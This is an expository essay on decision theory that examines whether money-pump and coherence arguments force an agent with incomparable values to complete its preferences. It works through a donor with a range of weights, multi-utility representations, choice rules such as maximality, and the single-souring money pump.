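# Whether coherence arguments force an agent with incomparable ends to complete its preferences

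## Incomparable ends and what the completeness axiom demands

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, wants and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account, an agent should prefer whichever option has the highest expected value, judged by its own beliefs and values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The theory assumes that the agent can rank any two options it might face, an assumption decision theorists call completeness.

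Many people seem to violate the completeness axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is far from obvious that a sensible person must rank one above the other or regard them as exactly equal. Yet Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that under orthodox theory someone who cannot rank two goods is simply irrational and gets no guidance, although such preferences are very common in ordinary life.

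Philosophers who defend the orthodox view mostly rely on coherence arguments. In these arguments, an agent acts on its suspect preferences at each step in a series of offers and ends up with something worse than it could have kept. It is much less clear than the textbook cases suggest that any such argument works against an agent that merely leaves some options unranked.

### A donor with two ends

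An end is something an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose a donor has two ends, human health and woodland, and enough money for one project. She scores every project on both, health first. Project A, a clinic, scores (8, 3), and Project B, a forest reserve, scores (3, 8). To get an overall score, she puts a weight *w* on health and 1 − *w* on woodland.

But she is confident only that health deserves at least 0.4 and at most 0.6 of the total weight, and nothing else she cares about narrows the range. So she prefers one project to another if and only if it scores higher at every weight in that range, and she is indifferent between them if they score the same at every weight in it.

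| Project | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 3) | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| B = (3, 8) | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| A− = (7.8, 3) | 4.92 | 5.40 | 5.88 |

The clinic's overall score is 3 + 5*w* and the reserve's is 8 − 5*w*. The reserve scores higher when the weight *w* is below 0.5 and the clinic scores higher when it is above 0.5, so the donor prefers neither. She isn't indifferent either, because the scores are equal only when *w* is exactly 0.5.

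A− is the same clinic treating slightly fewer patients, which lowers its health score to 7.8. It scores 0.2*w* less than A, a difference of 0.08 to 0.12 across her range of weights, so she definitely prefers A to A−. But A− scores higher than B when the weight on health is above about 0.51 and lower when it is below that, so she cannot rank A− and B either.

The terms here come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where the basic relation is "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but not the reverse. It is indifferent when the relation holds in both directions, and has a *preferential gap* when it holds in neither. A *souring* of an option is the same except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, and a *sweetening* is the same except that it is certainly better in one. A− is a souring of A.

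A souring, which makes one option slightly worse, distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference. A donor who puts a weight of exactly 0.5 on each end scores both A and B at 5.5 and is indifferent between them. If she is offered A− instead of A, she prefers B, 5.5 to 5.4. The donor with the range of weights is far less sensitive to such changes. She would prefer the reserve only if the clinic's health score fell from 8 to below about 6.33, and the clinic only if that score rose above 10.5.

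Sweetening one option, or improving it slightly, can also test whether two options are equal or incomparable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month course in oil painting better than the other. Adding a seventh day at the beach improves the holiday. This would make the holiday better than the course if the two had started out equal, but it need not do so if they are incomparable.

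Gustafsson defines gaps as insensitive in this way, and for good reason. If an agent satisfies expected utility theory and we relabel each of its indifferences as a gap, its vulnerability to bad trades doesn't change. So completeness has practical content only if gaps and indifference respond differently to small changes.

### Ignorance, unfinished comparison and forced choice

Several other conditions can look to an observer like a gap in preferences. One is ignorance. If the donor did not know how many patients the clinic would treat, she might well hesitate, but a survey could resolve that. In the example, she knows every score and still hesitates.

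An agent may also lack a ranking because it hasn't yet compared the options. If completeness required a stored ranking of every possible pair of options, no finite mind could satisfy it. Gustafsson instead treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them. He likens this to a pocket calculator, which contains no list of sums but can produce any sum on request. On this reading, an agent has a gap only if it would compare the two options and still rank neither at least as high as the other. This makes completeness a much more reasonable requirement, and it also means that an agent can't excuse a violation by saying it hasn't made the comparison yet.

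The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts incompleteness by how an agent could resolve it. Sometimes there is exactly one resolution, usually because the agent already has a settled ranking that reflection would uncover. Sometimes several resolutions are possible and it is undetermined which would result. Sometimes there is none, because the agent cannot weigh the considerations against each other at all, and the entry's example is comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. The donor's case has several resolutions, because she could adopt any weight in her range and her present preferences don't favour one over another.

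The donor still has to send the money somewhere. Under revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, so completeness follows from the fact that she inevitably chooses something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead take preference to be a judgment that explains choice. On that view, the donor can pick the reserve without thinking it at least as good as the clinic, as one picks a tin from a supermarket shelf.

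The behavioural approach can also allow for preference gaps if we observe more than one choice. Over many occasions, the donor might sometimes choose A and sometimes B when offered those two, and vary in the same way between A− and B, while always choosing A over A−. A donor who was indifferent between A and B would instead reliably choose B over A−.

### The four axioms and the single utility function

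Choices often involve chance, so the theory deals in *prospects*: options described by their possible final outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes. The donor's projects are sure prospects, with one outcome each. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about preferences between prospects, which in one common version are these:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.
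- **Transitivity.** Rankings carry over along a chain: when X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y stands in that same relation to Z, so does X.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds, whatever Z is, so long as there is some chance of each prize.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y by its lights, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse.

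Continuity is the least intuitive axiom. It rules out outcomes so terrible that no ordinary gain could justify any risk of them, however small. People accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though they often say that death is such an outcome.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when some function *u* assigns a number to each outcome in such a way that

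X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if Σ *u*(*o*)·*p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*)·*p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*),

where *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under prospect X, and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

A single utility function requires complete preferences because, given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. No such function can represent the donor's preferences. If *u*(A) were larger than *u*(B), she would prefer the clinic, and if *u*(B) were larger, she would prefer the reserve, but she prefers neither. If the two were equal, she would be indifferent between the clinic and the reserve. But then *u*(A−), which is below *u*(A), would also be below *u*(B), so she would prefer B to A−, and she doesn't.

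Completeness is the only axiom she breaks. If she judges gambles as she judges projects, by comparing expected scores at every weight in her range, her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. A set of utility functions, one for each weight, represents her preferences, and she prefers one gamble to another when all the functions agree. Theorists call this a *multi-utility representation*.

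The donor could also fill the gaps in her preferences. A *completion* of an agent's preferences is a complete ranking that keeps all her existing strict preferences. The donor gets a completion by settling on any one weight in the range. A weight of 0.45 gives the order B, A, A−, while 0.505 gives A, B, A− and 0.55 gives A, A−, B. All of them keep A above A−, her only original preference among the three projects. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask at least that some completion satisfy the other requirements of rationality. She easily meets that requirement, but it is more demanding to require that she adopt a completion.

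### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

People usually defend an axiom by showing what happens to those who violate it, and the clearest case is a cycle. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the original example in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it. A university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean, who knows all this, charges her $20 to swap the full post for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap back to the full post. She has now paid $60 for the contract she was first offered.

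For this to work, she must be willing to pay at least a small amount to satisfy each of her preferences. She must also not know which offers are coming. Gustafsson regards that as a flaw, since losing money to someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you are irrational. A proper *money pump* is therefore a sequence of offers, known in advance, through which an agent pays for what it could have kept for free.

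How the professor fares when she knows the sequence depends on how she chooses:

- *Myopic choice* treats each decision as if it were the last. A myopic professor makes all three swaps and loses her $60.
- *Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's later choices and choosing now in the light of them, usually by *backward induction*, that is, by reasoning from the last decision to the first. A sophisticated professor sees that if she ever holds the associate contract she will pay to return to the full professorship. Taking the associate contract therefore amounts to buying back the full post, and she likes the assistant post better. She makes one swap, stops there, and has a job she prefers to the one she started with.
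- *Resolute choice* means adopting a plan and following it even where one would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute professor can decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and then refuse.

She can avoid this version of the pump by looking ahead, but not a slightly rearranged one. The dean first asks for a small fee to leave her alone with the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post at no charge, and if she refuses that as well, for the assistant post. She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship. Knowing this, she would accept the associate post when it was offered, because she prefers it to the assistant one. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up as an associate professor. She prefers the full professorship minus a small fee to that, so she pays.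 She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers, but given her preferences, she would not carry out that plan unless she were resolute.

Her preferences require the payment, whereas a gap only allows a loss. The donor could swap A for B and then B for A−, a worse version of A, without going against any preference, but her preferences don't oblige her to make either swap. Much of the later argument concerns whether a cleverer sequence of offers can oblige her to make such swaps.

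### What rationality requires and what agents will do

Money pumps have been used to support two different claims about completeness. The normative claim is that rationality requires complete preferences, so anyone with a gap in their preferences has made a mistake. The predictive claim is that capable agents will in fact have complete preferences, because agents who are good at getting what they want will not keep following *dominated plans*, which are plans whose results they disprefer to those of another available plan. Writers on AI safety have used the predictive claim to argue that advanced artificial agents will behave like maximisers of expected utility.

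Evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for the other. Gustafsson, who defends the normative claim, thinks it irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet a scheming dean, because whether a person is rational should not depend on which situations happen to come up. On his view, a single possible case is enough to show that having gaps is irrational. A prediction, however, depends heavily on how often an agent faces offers of the damaging kind and how much it loses by them. It also depends on whether the learning, training or competition that shapes the agent responds to the losses by filling the gaps. The agent might instead develop a less demanding habit, such as remembering what it has already turned down and never settling for a worse version of it. So gaps could be irrational even if a person kept them for life without losing any money, and training could remove an agent's gaps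 even if rationality never required it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not by itself show that the donor must settle on a weight, or that she eventually will. Completeness is one of its premises, and the theorem does not involve losses, trades or exploitation.

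## Utility theory without completeness, 1944 to 1986

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. In their 1944 book they admitted that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can't say which of two things she prefers, or that they are equally desirable. They thought this was a question of fact that deserved more study. They assumed completeness anyway, partly because indifference curves needed it too. Most economists then used these curves, which join the bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally, and considered them a more cautious tool than numerical utility. But a consumer has indifference curves only if she can compare all bundles, and if she can also compare all gambles, she has a numerical utility, which makes the curves unnecessary.

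Their method of measuring utility depends on the axiom. Suppose the donor could fund a gamble that yields an outstanding project, scoring (10, 10), with probability *p* and otherwise achieves nothing, scoring (0, 0). Its expected score is 10*p* whatever weight she puts on health. A donor who puts a weight of exactly 0.5 on health scores the clinic at 5.5, so she switches from the clinic to the gamble when *p* passes 0.55, and 0.55 can serve as the clinic's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The donor with a range of weights has no single switching point. She prefers the clinic when *p* is below 0.5 and the gamble when *p* is above 0.6, and has a preferential gap in between.

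Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that a utility theory without completeness was possible. They expected it to represent utility in many dimensions instead of as a single number, judged this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop the theory.

### Aumann's one-way utility

Eighteen years later, the mathematician Robert Aumann worked out such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that all of them describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness was hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. In an example of his that Gustafsson retells, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which she is indifferent.

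Aumann proved that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, an agent who satisfies suitable versions of the other axioms still has a utility function *u* with these properties:

- if she prefers X to Y, the expected value of *u* is higher for X than for Y;
- if she is indifferent between X and Y, the expected values are equal.

Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the implications also hold in reverse, so anyone who knows the utility function can infer the preferences. An Aumann utility doesn't allow this inference. At a weight of 0.45, the donor's clinic scores 5.25 and her reserve 5.75. This scoring is an Aumann utility for her because it respects every preference she has, but someone who saw only these numbers would wrongly conclude that she prefers the reserve.

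The function is no longer unique either. The scorings at 0.45 and 0.55 are both consistent with the donor's preferences but rank the clinic and the reserve in opposite orders, so no change of zero or unit turns one into the other.

A one-way utility is still useful for making decisions, because if the donor maximises any one of these functions, she will never choose a project when she prefers another available one. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that another theorem in the original paper was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

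### From one function to a set

Giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single number does not fully represent the donor's preferences. The gamble above gives the clinic (A) and the reserve the same range, from 0.5 to 0.6, and gives A−, the slightly worse clinic, a range from 0.492 to 0.588. The ranges for A and A− overlap almost completely, although the donor definitely prefers A. Her preference consists in A scoring higher than A− *at each weight*, which the separate ranges do not show.

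A multi-utility representation keeps this information because it compares options one function at a time. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that any preference relation over gambles that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness has such a representation. Their theorem allows infinitely many prizes, as long as the prizes form a compact metric space. In their version, X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when X's expected value is at least as high as Y's under every function in the set. This differs from the donor's rule only where two options tie at some weights and not at others.

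One can recover all the agent's preferences from the set, which is not possible with Aumann's single function. Different sets can represent the same preferences, but they all have the same span, meaning everything one can get by averaging and rescaling their members. The donor's score for any project changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so a project that scores higher than another at both 0.4 and 0.6 also does so at every weight between them. The two end weights therefore represent her preferences as well as the full range does.

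Imprecise beliefs can produce gaps in preferences in the same way. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes agents with one utility function and a set of probability distributions, agents with one distribution and a set of utility functions, and agents who are imprecise about both. The last case is mathematically awkward because a blend of two acceptable pairs of beliefs and values need not be acceptable. Nau also points out that incomplete preferences can describe a group whose members disagree. A committee that favours a project only when all its members do would behave much like the donor.

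### Clarinet or law

These theorems describe an agent with incomplete preferences but don't show that a reasonable person could be one. Philosophers have mostly relied on examples to show that. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes someone who could become a clarinettist or a lawyer and judges neither career better than the other. A slightly higher salary in law would make the legal career better than it was, but need not make it better than the musical one. Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability.

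Leonard Savage discussed small improvements in 1954 as a way of testing apparent indifference. In 1974, Ronald de Sousa described a person who seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and giving it up for $1,000. If she really were indifferent, she should clearly prefer $1,500 to keeping her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the options were incomparable.

In its usual form, the small-improvement argument runs as follows:

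1. The person prefers neither the legal career nor the clarinet career to the other.
2. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one.
3. She does not prefer the better-paid legal career to the clarinet.
4. If she preferred the better-paid legal career to the original one and were indifferent between the original one and the clarinet, she would prefer the better-paid legal career to the clarinet.
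5. So, by 2, 3 and 4, she is not indifferent between the original legal career and the clarinet.
6. So, by 1 and 5, she neither prefers one of the two nor is indifferent between them, and her preferences are incomplete.

The first three premises come from the example, and the fourth follows from transitivity. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument from Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument gets its conclusion by favouring one disputed axiom over another. Someone who starts from completeness can accept the first three premises and infer that the person is indifferent between the original legal career and the clarinet, in which case premise 4 is false and her preferences violate transitivity. The example shows only that one can't keep completeness, transitivity and all the judgments in it.

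Some formulations appear to avoid transitivity. Messerli and Reuter suppose that the two careers are equally good, swap one for the other in premise 3, and derive a contradiction with premise 2. Raleigh replies that equally good things need not be identical. They can replace each other in every comparison only if something like premise 4 already holds.

Donald Regan rejected the judgments themselves, arguing that a fully rational person would never be justified in making them and should say only that she is uncertain which career is better. This fairly describes many real hesitations about careers, where people know little about how either life would go. It fits the donor less well, since she knows every score.

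Raleigh is right that the example can't decide between the axioms by itself, but the donor's case gives a separate reason to keep transitivity. If X beats Y at every weight in her range and Y beats Z at every weight, X must beat Z at every weight. Under the reversed argument, she would be indifferent between the reserve and each of two clinics, even though she definitely prefers one clinic to the other. This misdescribes how she compares them. Raleigh also has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness, but argues that defending it takes much more work.

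### Gaps and indeterminate preferences

Someone who accepts transitivity can still resist the conclusion. In *The Small Improvement Argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". One can hold that every man either is tall or isn't, even if there may be no exact height at which a man becomes tall. John Broome developed a similar view of hard comparisons in the 1990s.

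On the incomplete reading, the donor neither prefers the clinic or the reserve nor is indifferent between them. On the indeterminate reading, she has a complete ranking based on some exact weight between 0.4 and 0.6, but nothing about her settles which weight it is. It is then true that she prefers the clinic, prefers the reserve or is indifferent, but there is no fact about which. Premises 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are too strong on this reading, because a person with indeterminate preferences can decline to say that she prefers the better-paid legal career to the clarinet, but she can't truthfully say that she doesn't prefer it.

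Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate, even though an agent would hesitate over the same pairs either way. Suppose she regards X as at least as good as Y, and Y as at least as good as Z, but does not regard X as at least as good as Z. If her preferences are complete, she must prefer Z to X. Her preferences then form a cycle, and an exploiter can lead her around it by adding a small bonus wherever she is merely indifferent. If her preferences may be incomplete, she might instead have a gap between X and Z, in which case she has no preference for Z over X to complete the cycle.

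The standard money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, so one can't cite it as a reason to give up completeness. This limits how far money pumps can help with Raleigh's problem.

The two readings also differ over the donor's trades of A for B and then B for A−. A ranks above A− at every exact weight, so at least one of the two swaps is a mistake at each. At 0.45 she should have refused the second, at 0.55 the first, and at 0.505 both. If her preferences are complete but indeterminate, at least one swap certainly went against them, even if no one can say which. Neither swap goes against any of her preferences if she has a real gap. A money pump argument against gaps must show that she is at fault on this second reading.

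### What an agent with gaps may choose

Under the usual textbook rule, an agent should choose an option that is at least as preferred as every alternative. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls this rule optimality and points out that it fails when preferences have gaps. If the donor had to choose between the clinic and the reserve, the rule would permit neither, although it seems reasonable for her to fund either.

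The economist Amartya Sen's alternative, maximality, permits any option unless the agent prefers another available option to it. Under this rule the donor may fund the clinic or the reserve, and if A− is also available, the rule excludes only A−. But maximality can also permit an option that is not best at any exact weight. Suppose Project C, a park with a small health centre, scores (5.2, 5.2), and therefore 5.2 at every weight. The clinic scores less than C when the weight on health is below 0.44, and the reserve scores less than C when the weight is above 0.56. The donor therefore prefers neither of them to C, and maximality permits her to choose it, even though either the clinic or the reserve scores at least 5.5 at every weight.

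Isaac Levi's rule in *Hard Choices* (1986) excludes C. Levi thought that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict among their values, and that acting does not resolve it. Such a person treats several ways of evaluating her options as permissible, and may choose only an option that ranks best on at least one of them. If several options pass this test, she may use a secondary consideration, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome, to choose among them, though this does not settle the original conflict. Raleigh notes that Levi also accused revealed preference theory of begging the question by assuming completeness.

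Maximality and Levi's rule agree more closely if she can toss a coin. A fair gamble between the clinic and the reserve has an expected score of 5.5 at every weight, so by her own rule she prefers it to option C. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) disputes whether agents with gaps in their preferences should judge gambles between incomparable outcomes this way.

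Bradley's own objection to maximality concerns indifference. A teacher knows her students' marks only within ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is clearly worse at maths and not clearly better at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because neither is clearly better at either subject. This violates transitivity, which would put Ann above Carol, but Bradley doesn't think the teacher has to draw that conclusion.

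If there is one prize, maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol. Bradley finds this odd, since Carol is ranked equal to Bob, whom maximality rules out. Under his rule, *strong maximality*, the teacher first removes any student to whom she prefers another, then any student she ranks equal to one already removed, and so on until no further removals are required. She therefore removes Bob, then Carol, and gives the prize to Ann.

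The example is open to doubt because the teacher might just as well leave Bob and Carol unranked, since each is clearly better at one subject. Her ranking would then be transitive. Bradley proves that the two rules agree whenever preferences are transitive, so the choice between them makes no difference to the donor.

| Rule | What it permits | Donor's permissible choices from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
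| Optimality | Options at least as preferred as every other | None |
| Maximality | Options to which she prefers no other | A, B, C |
| Strong maximality | Options that survive repeated removal | A, B, C |
| Levi's rule, before secondary considerations | Options that are best at some weight in her range | A, B |

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small Amendment Arguments*, show that the small-improvement argument is one of three arguments of the same type with the same conclusion. They derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that none of these arguments need be a problem for rational choice, and that there is arguably a problem only if the underlying relation is complete.

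If the person choosing a career has a gap between the clarinet and both legal careers, strong maximality removes the lower-paid legal career and lets her choose either of the others. If her preferences are instead complete and she is indifferent between the clarinet and both legal careers, the rule removes all three options, leaving her no permissible choice. It removes the lower-paid legal career because she prefers the better-paid one, the clarinet because she is indifferent between it and the lower-paid career, and the better-paid career because she is indifferent between it and the clarinet.

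### When a completion exists

The person with complete preferences runs into trouble because her preferences contain a cycle. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, and she regards the original as at least as good as the clarinet and the clarinet as at least as good as the better-paid career. Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option in a finite set exactly when there is no such cycle, meaning no chain of "at least as preferred as" that returns to its starting point and contains a strict preference.

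Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any strict partial ranking has a complete extension. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved more generally that a preference relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if it has no cycle containing a strict preference. Such an extension fills the gaps in an agent's preferences while keeping her existing indifferences and strict preferences.

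Such a cycle rules out a completion. Suppose the agent regards X as at least as good as Y and Y as at least as good as Z, but prefers Z to X. Any transitive ranking that kept the first two comparisons would make X at least as good as Z, which contradicts the third.

When there is no such cycle, one can build a completion step by step. The first step adds every comparison that follows from the existing ones by transitivity. The next takes any remaining gap, say between X and Y, puts X above Y, and adds whatever follows from that. Putting X above Y could contradict an earlier preference only if a chain of comparisons already led from Y to X, and then there would have been no gap between them. Repeating this second step fills every gap if there are finitely many options, but with infinitely many the proof needs the axiom of choice or something similar.

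For the donor's A, A− and B, this procedure yields the same three orders she could reach by settling on a weight, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a completion will satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. The donor has completions that do, one for each weight in her range, but adding a requirement on the completion generally calls for a stricter test. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) found the exact test for convexity, the requirement that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse one.

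Bradley concludes that agents with gaps in their preferences need only avoid cycles containing a strict preference, and that avoiding these cycles protects them from money pumps. It does protect them from pumps like the dean's, which lead the professor round a cycle. But the donor has no cycle in her preferences, and maximality still permits her to swap A for B when those are the two options, and then B for A−.

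## The first money pump against incomplete preferences and the early replies

The philosopher Ruth Chang turned this pair of swaps into a challenge in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection on incommensurable values. She imagines that she is about to drink a cup of hot, fresh tea when someone offers her coffee for it. She can't compare the two for taste, so she accepts. Before she sips the coffee, the same person offers her tea that is cooler and less fresh than the first. She can't compare that with the coffee either, so she swaps again. She ends up with lukewarm tea, which she definitely finds less tasty than the hot tea she started with.

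Chang was attacking the view that people can be justified in choosing between options they can't compare, not defending the completeness axiom. On Raz's version of that view, reason narrows the options to the eligible ones, and the will picks one. Chang replied that both swaps would then be justified too, and that someone who kept making such swaps with everything she values would end up with a life barely worth living. She called such a person a "merit pump" and asked her opponents to explain, without an ad hoc rule, why reason forbids becoming one. She thought her other objection was more serious. She argued that a justification always depends on some comparison, since the fact that dinner will be fun can't justify going out if staying at home would be much more fun.

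Chang doubted that any options are incomparable. She thought that in many hard cases the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Parity doesn't obviously remove the difficulty, because a small improvement need not break parity either. Someone who thinks she may choose freely between things on a par can make the same two swaps and end up with the same lukewarm tea.

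### The donor's two steps

Gustafsson calls the general form of Chang's example the *single-souring money pump*. Chang's agent doesn't expect the second offer, whereas Gustafsson's agent knows both offers in advance.

Suppose the donor has pledged her money to the clinic, A. A broker offers to redirect the pledge to the forest reserve, B. If she agrees, he will offer to send the money back to the clinic, minus a fee that turns A into A−.

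```
Step 1 ─┬─ keep the pledge ────────────────────→  A   (8, 3)
        └─ redirect it ──  Step 2 ─┬─ stay ────→  B   (3, 8)
                                   └─ go back ─→  A−  (7.8, 3)
```

If she redirects the money and then goes back, she ends up with A−, although she could have had A by doing nothing. This plan is dominated, but neither step goes against her preferences.

At step 2 she has a preferential gap between A− and B, so she may take either. If she chooses myopically at step 1, she compares A with B, has no preference, and may redirect the money. If she chooses sophisticatedly, she first considers what she would do at step 2. The professor had a preference at the last step, but the donor has none, so backward induction doesn't rule out either choice. If she expects to stay with the reserve, redirecting the pledge amounts to taking B instead of A, which her preferences allow.

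She does make a mistake if she redirects the pledge intending to go back, because she is then choosing A− when she could have A, which she prefers. She appears to make no mistake if she redirects the money meaning to fund the reserve, and then goes back because she has no reason not to.

### What the broker can count on

A money pump is *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is *non-forcing* if going along is never irrational but at least one step is optional. Gustafsson credits this distinction to a 2010 paper he wrote with Espinoza. The dean's rearranged scheme is forcing, because the professor's preferences require her to pay. The broker's scheme is non-forcing, because the donor could keep her pledge at step 1, or stay with the reserve at step 2, without going against any of her preferences.

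This makes the pump a poor way to earn money. If the donor redirects her pledge and then stays with the reserve, the broker moves her money from one good cause to another and collects nothing. If she tosses a fair coin at each step, he collects his fee only one time in four.

A broker could do much better by charging for every swap. Suppose each swap takes a further 0.2 off the main score of the project she moves to. She goes from a clinic at (8, 3) to a reserve at (3, 7.8), then to a clinic at (7.6, 3), and after 22 swaps she has a clinic at (3.6, 3). No swap goes against her preferences, because each new project scores higher than the one she gives up at some weight in her range. If only the clinic's score fell, she would stop much sooner. After eight rounds its health score would be 6.4, and she would refuse a clinic at 6.2 because she would prefer the reserve.

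Whether she is sure to lose therefore depends on what she does when she has no preference. Martin Peterson worked on when gaps lead to a sure loss in 2007, and Eric Danan did so in 2010. Three simple habits, followed one offer at a time, have very different results:

| Donor's habit when she has no preference | Result of the broker's original scheme | Result if he charges for every swap and keeps offering |
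|---|---|---|
| Accept the swap | A− for certain | A clinic at (3.6, 3) after 22 offers |
| Toss a fair coin | A− one time in four | The same clinic after 44 offers on average |
| Keep what she has | A | A |

Peterson argued that it must be permissible to accept the first swap. Gustafsson points out that Peterson's argument assumes the agent chooses myopically. A donor who looks ahead can see that redirecting the pledge might lead to A−, and she may count that against redirecting it.

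### Blameless steps and a faulty sequence

Even if the broker makes no profit, a defender of completeness can find the case troubling. The donor can knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free, which Gustafsson takes to be irrational, and it is hard to say when she went wrong. At step 1 she gave up A for B, which she liked no less, and few people would have criticised her if she had then kept B. At step 2 she could no longer have A, and she didn't prefer B to A−.

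Gustafsson argues that if an agent's preferences and individual choices are all rational, the sequence of choices must be too. People choose at particular moments, so a ban on a sequence couldn't steer anyone away from completing it if no single choice violated the ban. So either the donor's preferences or one of her choices must be irrational. He later faults the choice at step 1, and uses that verdict to build a pump meant to be forcing.

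Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose objection Gustafsson discusses, thinks that a sequence can be irrational even when each step is acceptable. Some weights in the donor's range support redirecting the pledge and others support going back, but no single weight supports both. This seems to describe her mistake well, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson's point. When she decides at step 2, a weight that favours going back is still as acceptable as before, and she need not worry that she relied on a different weight earlier.

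The same difficulty arises without a broker. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden about someone who can't compare a safari with a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday she puts $50 into one of two boxes, each of which contains the tickets for one of the holidays. On Tuesday she takes one box. Adding $50 to either holiday doesn't make her prefer it to the other, so it seems permissible for her to put the money in with the safari tickets and then take the scuba tickets. She would then get the scuba holiday without the $50, when she could have had both.

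Bradley identifies three attractive claims that can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- An option is permissible if it passes the test of maximality.
- It is impermissible to take the box without the money.

Peterson and Elga reject incomplete preferences. Hedden seems to accept that one may take the box without the money. Bradley instead denies that maximality is enough to make a choice permissible. Broome and Mandler reply in a similar way to Bradley, since each looks for something besides the agent's preferences that could keep her from taking the second swap.

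### Broome on changing one's mind

Chang had allowed that a theory which ties justification to past choices might escape her pump. The agent's own decision is the obvious source of such justification. When the donor redirects her pledge, she intends to fund the reserve. If an intention gives one a reason to carry it out, she has a reason at step 2 to stay with the reserve, and that reason might be enough to settle her choice.

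Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that intentions are not reasons. If they were, people could create reasons for themselves by making decisions, and deciding to do something unjustified could make it what they should do. On this view, the donor's decision to fund the reserve doesn't itself give her a reason to fund it.

But Broome thinks intentions bind people in another way. Someone who intends to do something must either do it or repudiate the intention, though she needs no reason to repudiate it. Broome's example is Abraham, who must choose between obeying God and saving his son Isaac. Suppose these options are incommensurable. If Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and then turns back, he saves him, but the outcome is worse than if he had stayed at home. He is in the same position as the donor at step 2.

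Broome's requirement forbids a donor to switch back to the clinic while she still intends to fund the reserve. If she deliberately changes her mind first, she satisfies the requirement but still ends up with A−. The requirement may help explain why merit pumps are rare in ordinary life, since people seldom reopen a settled decision when nothing has changed. It protects her less against a broker, because each of his offers gives her an occasion to reconsider.

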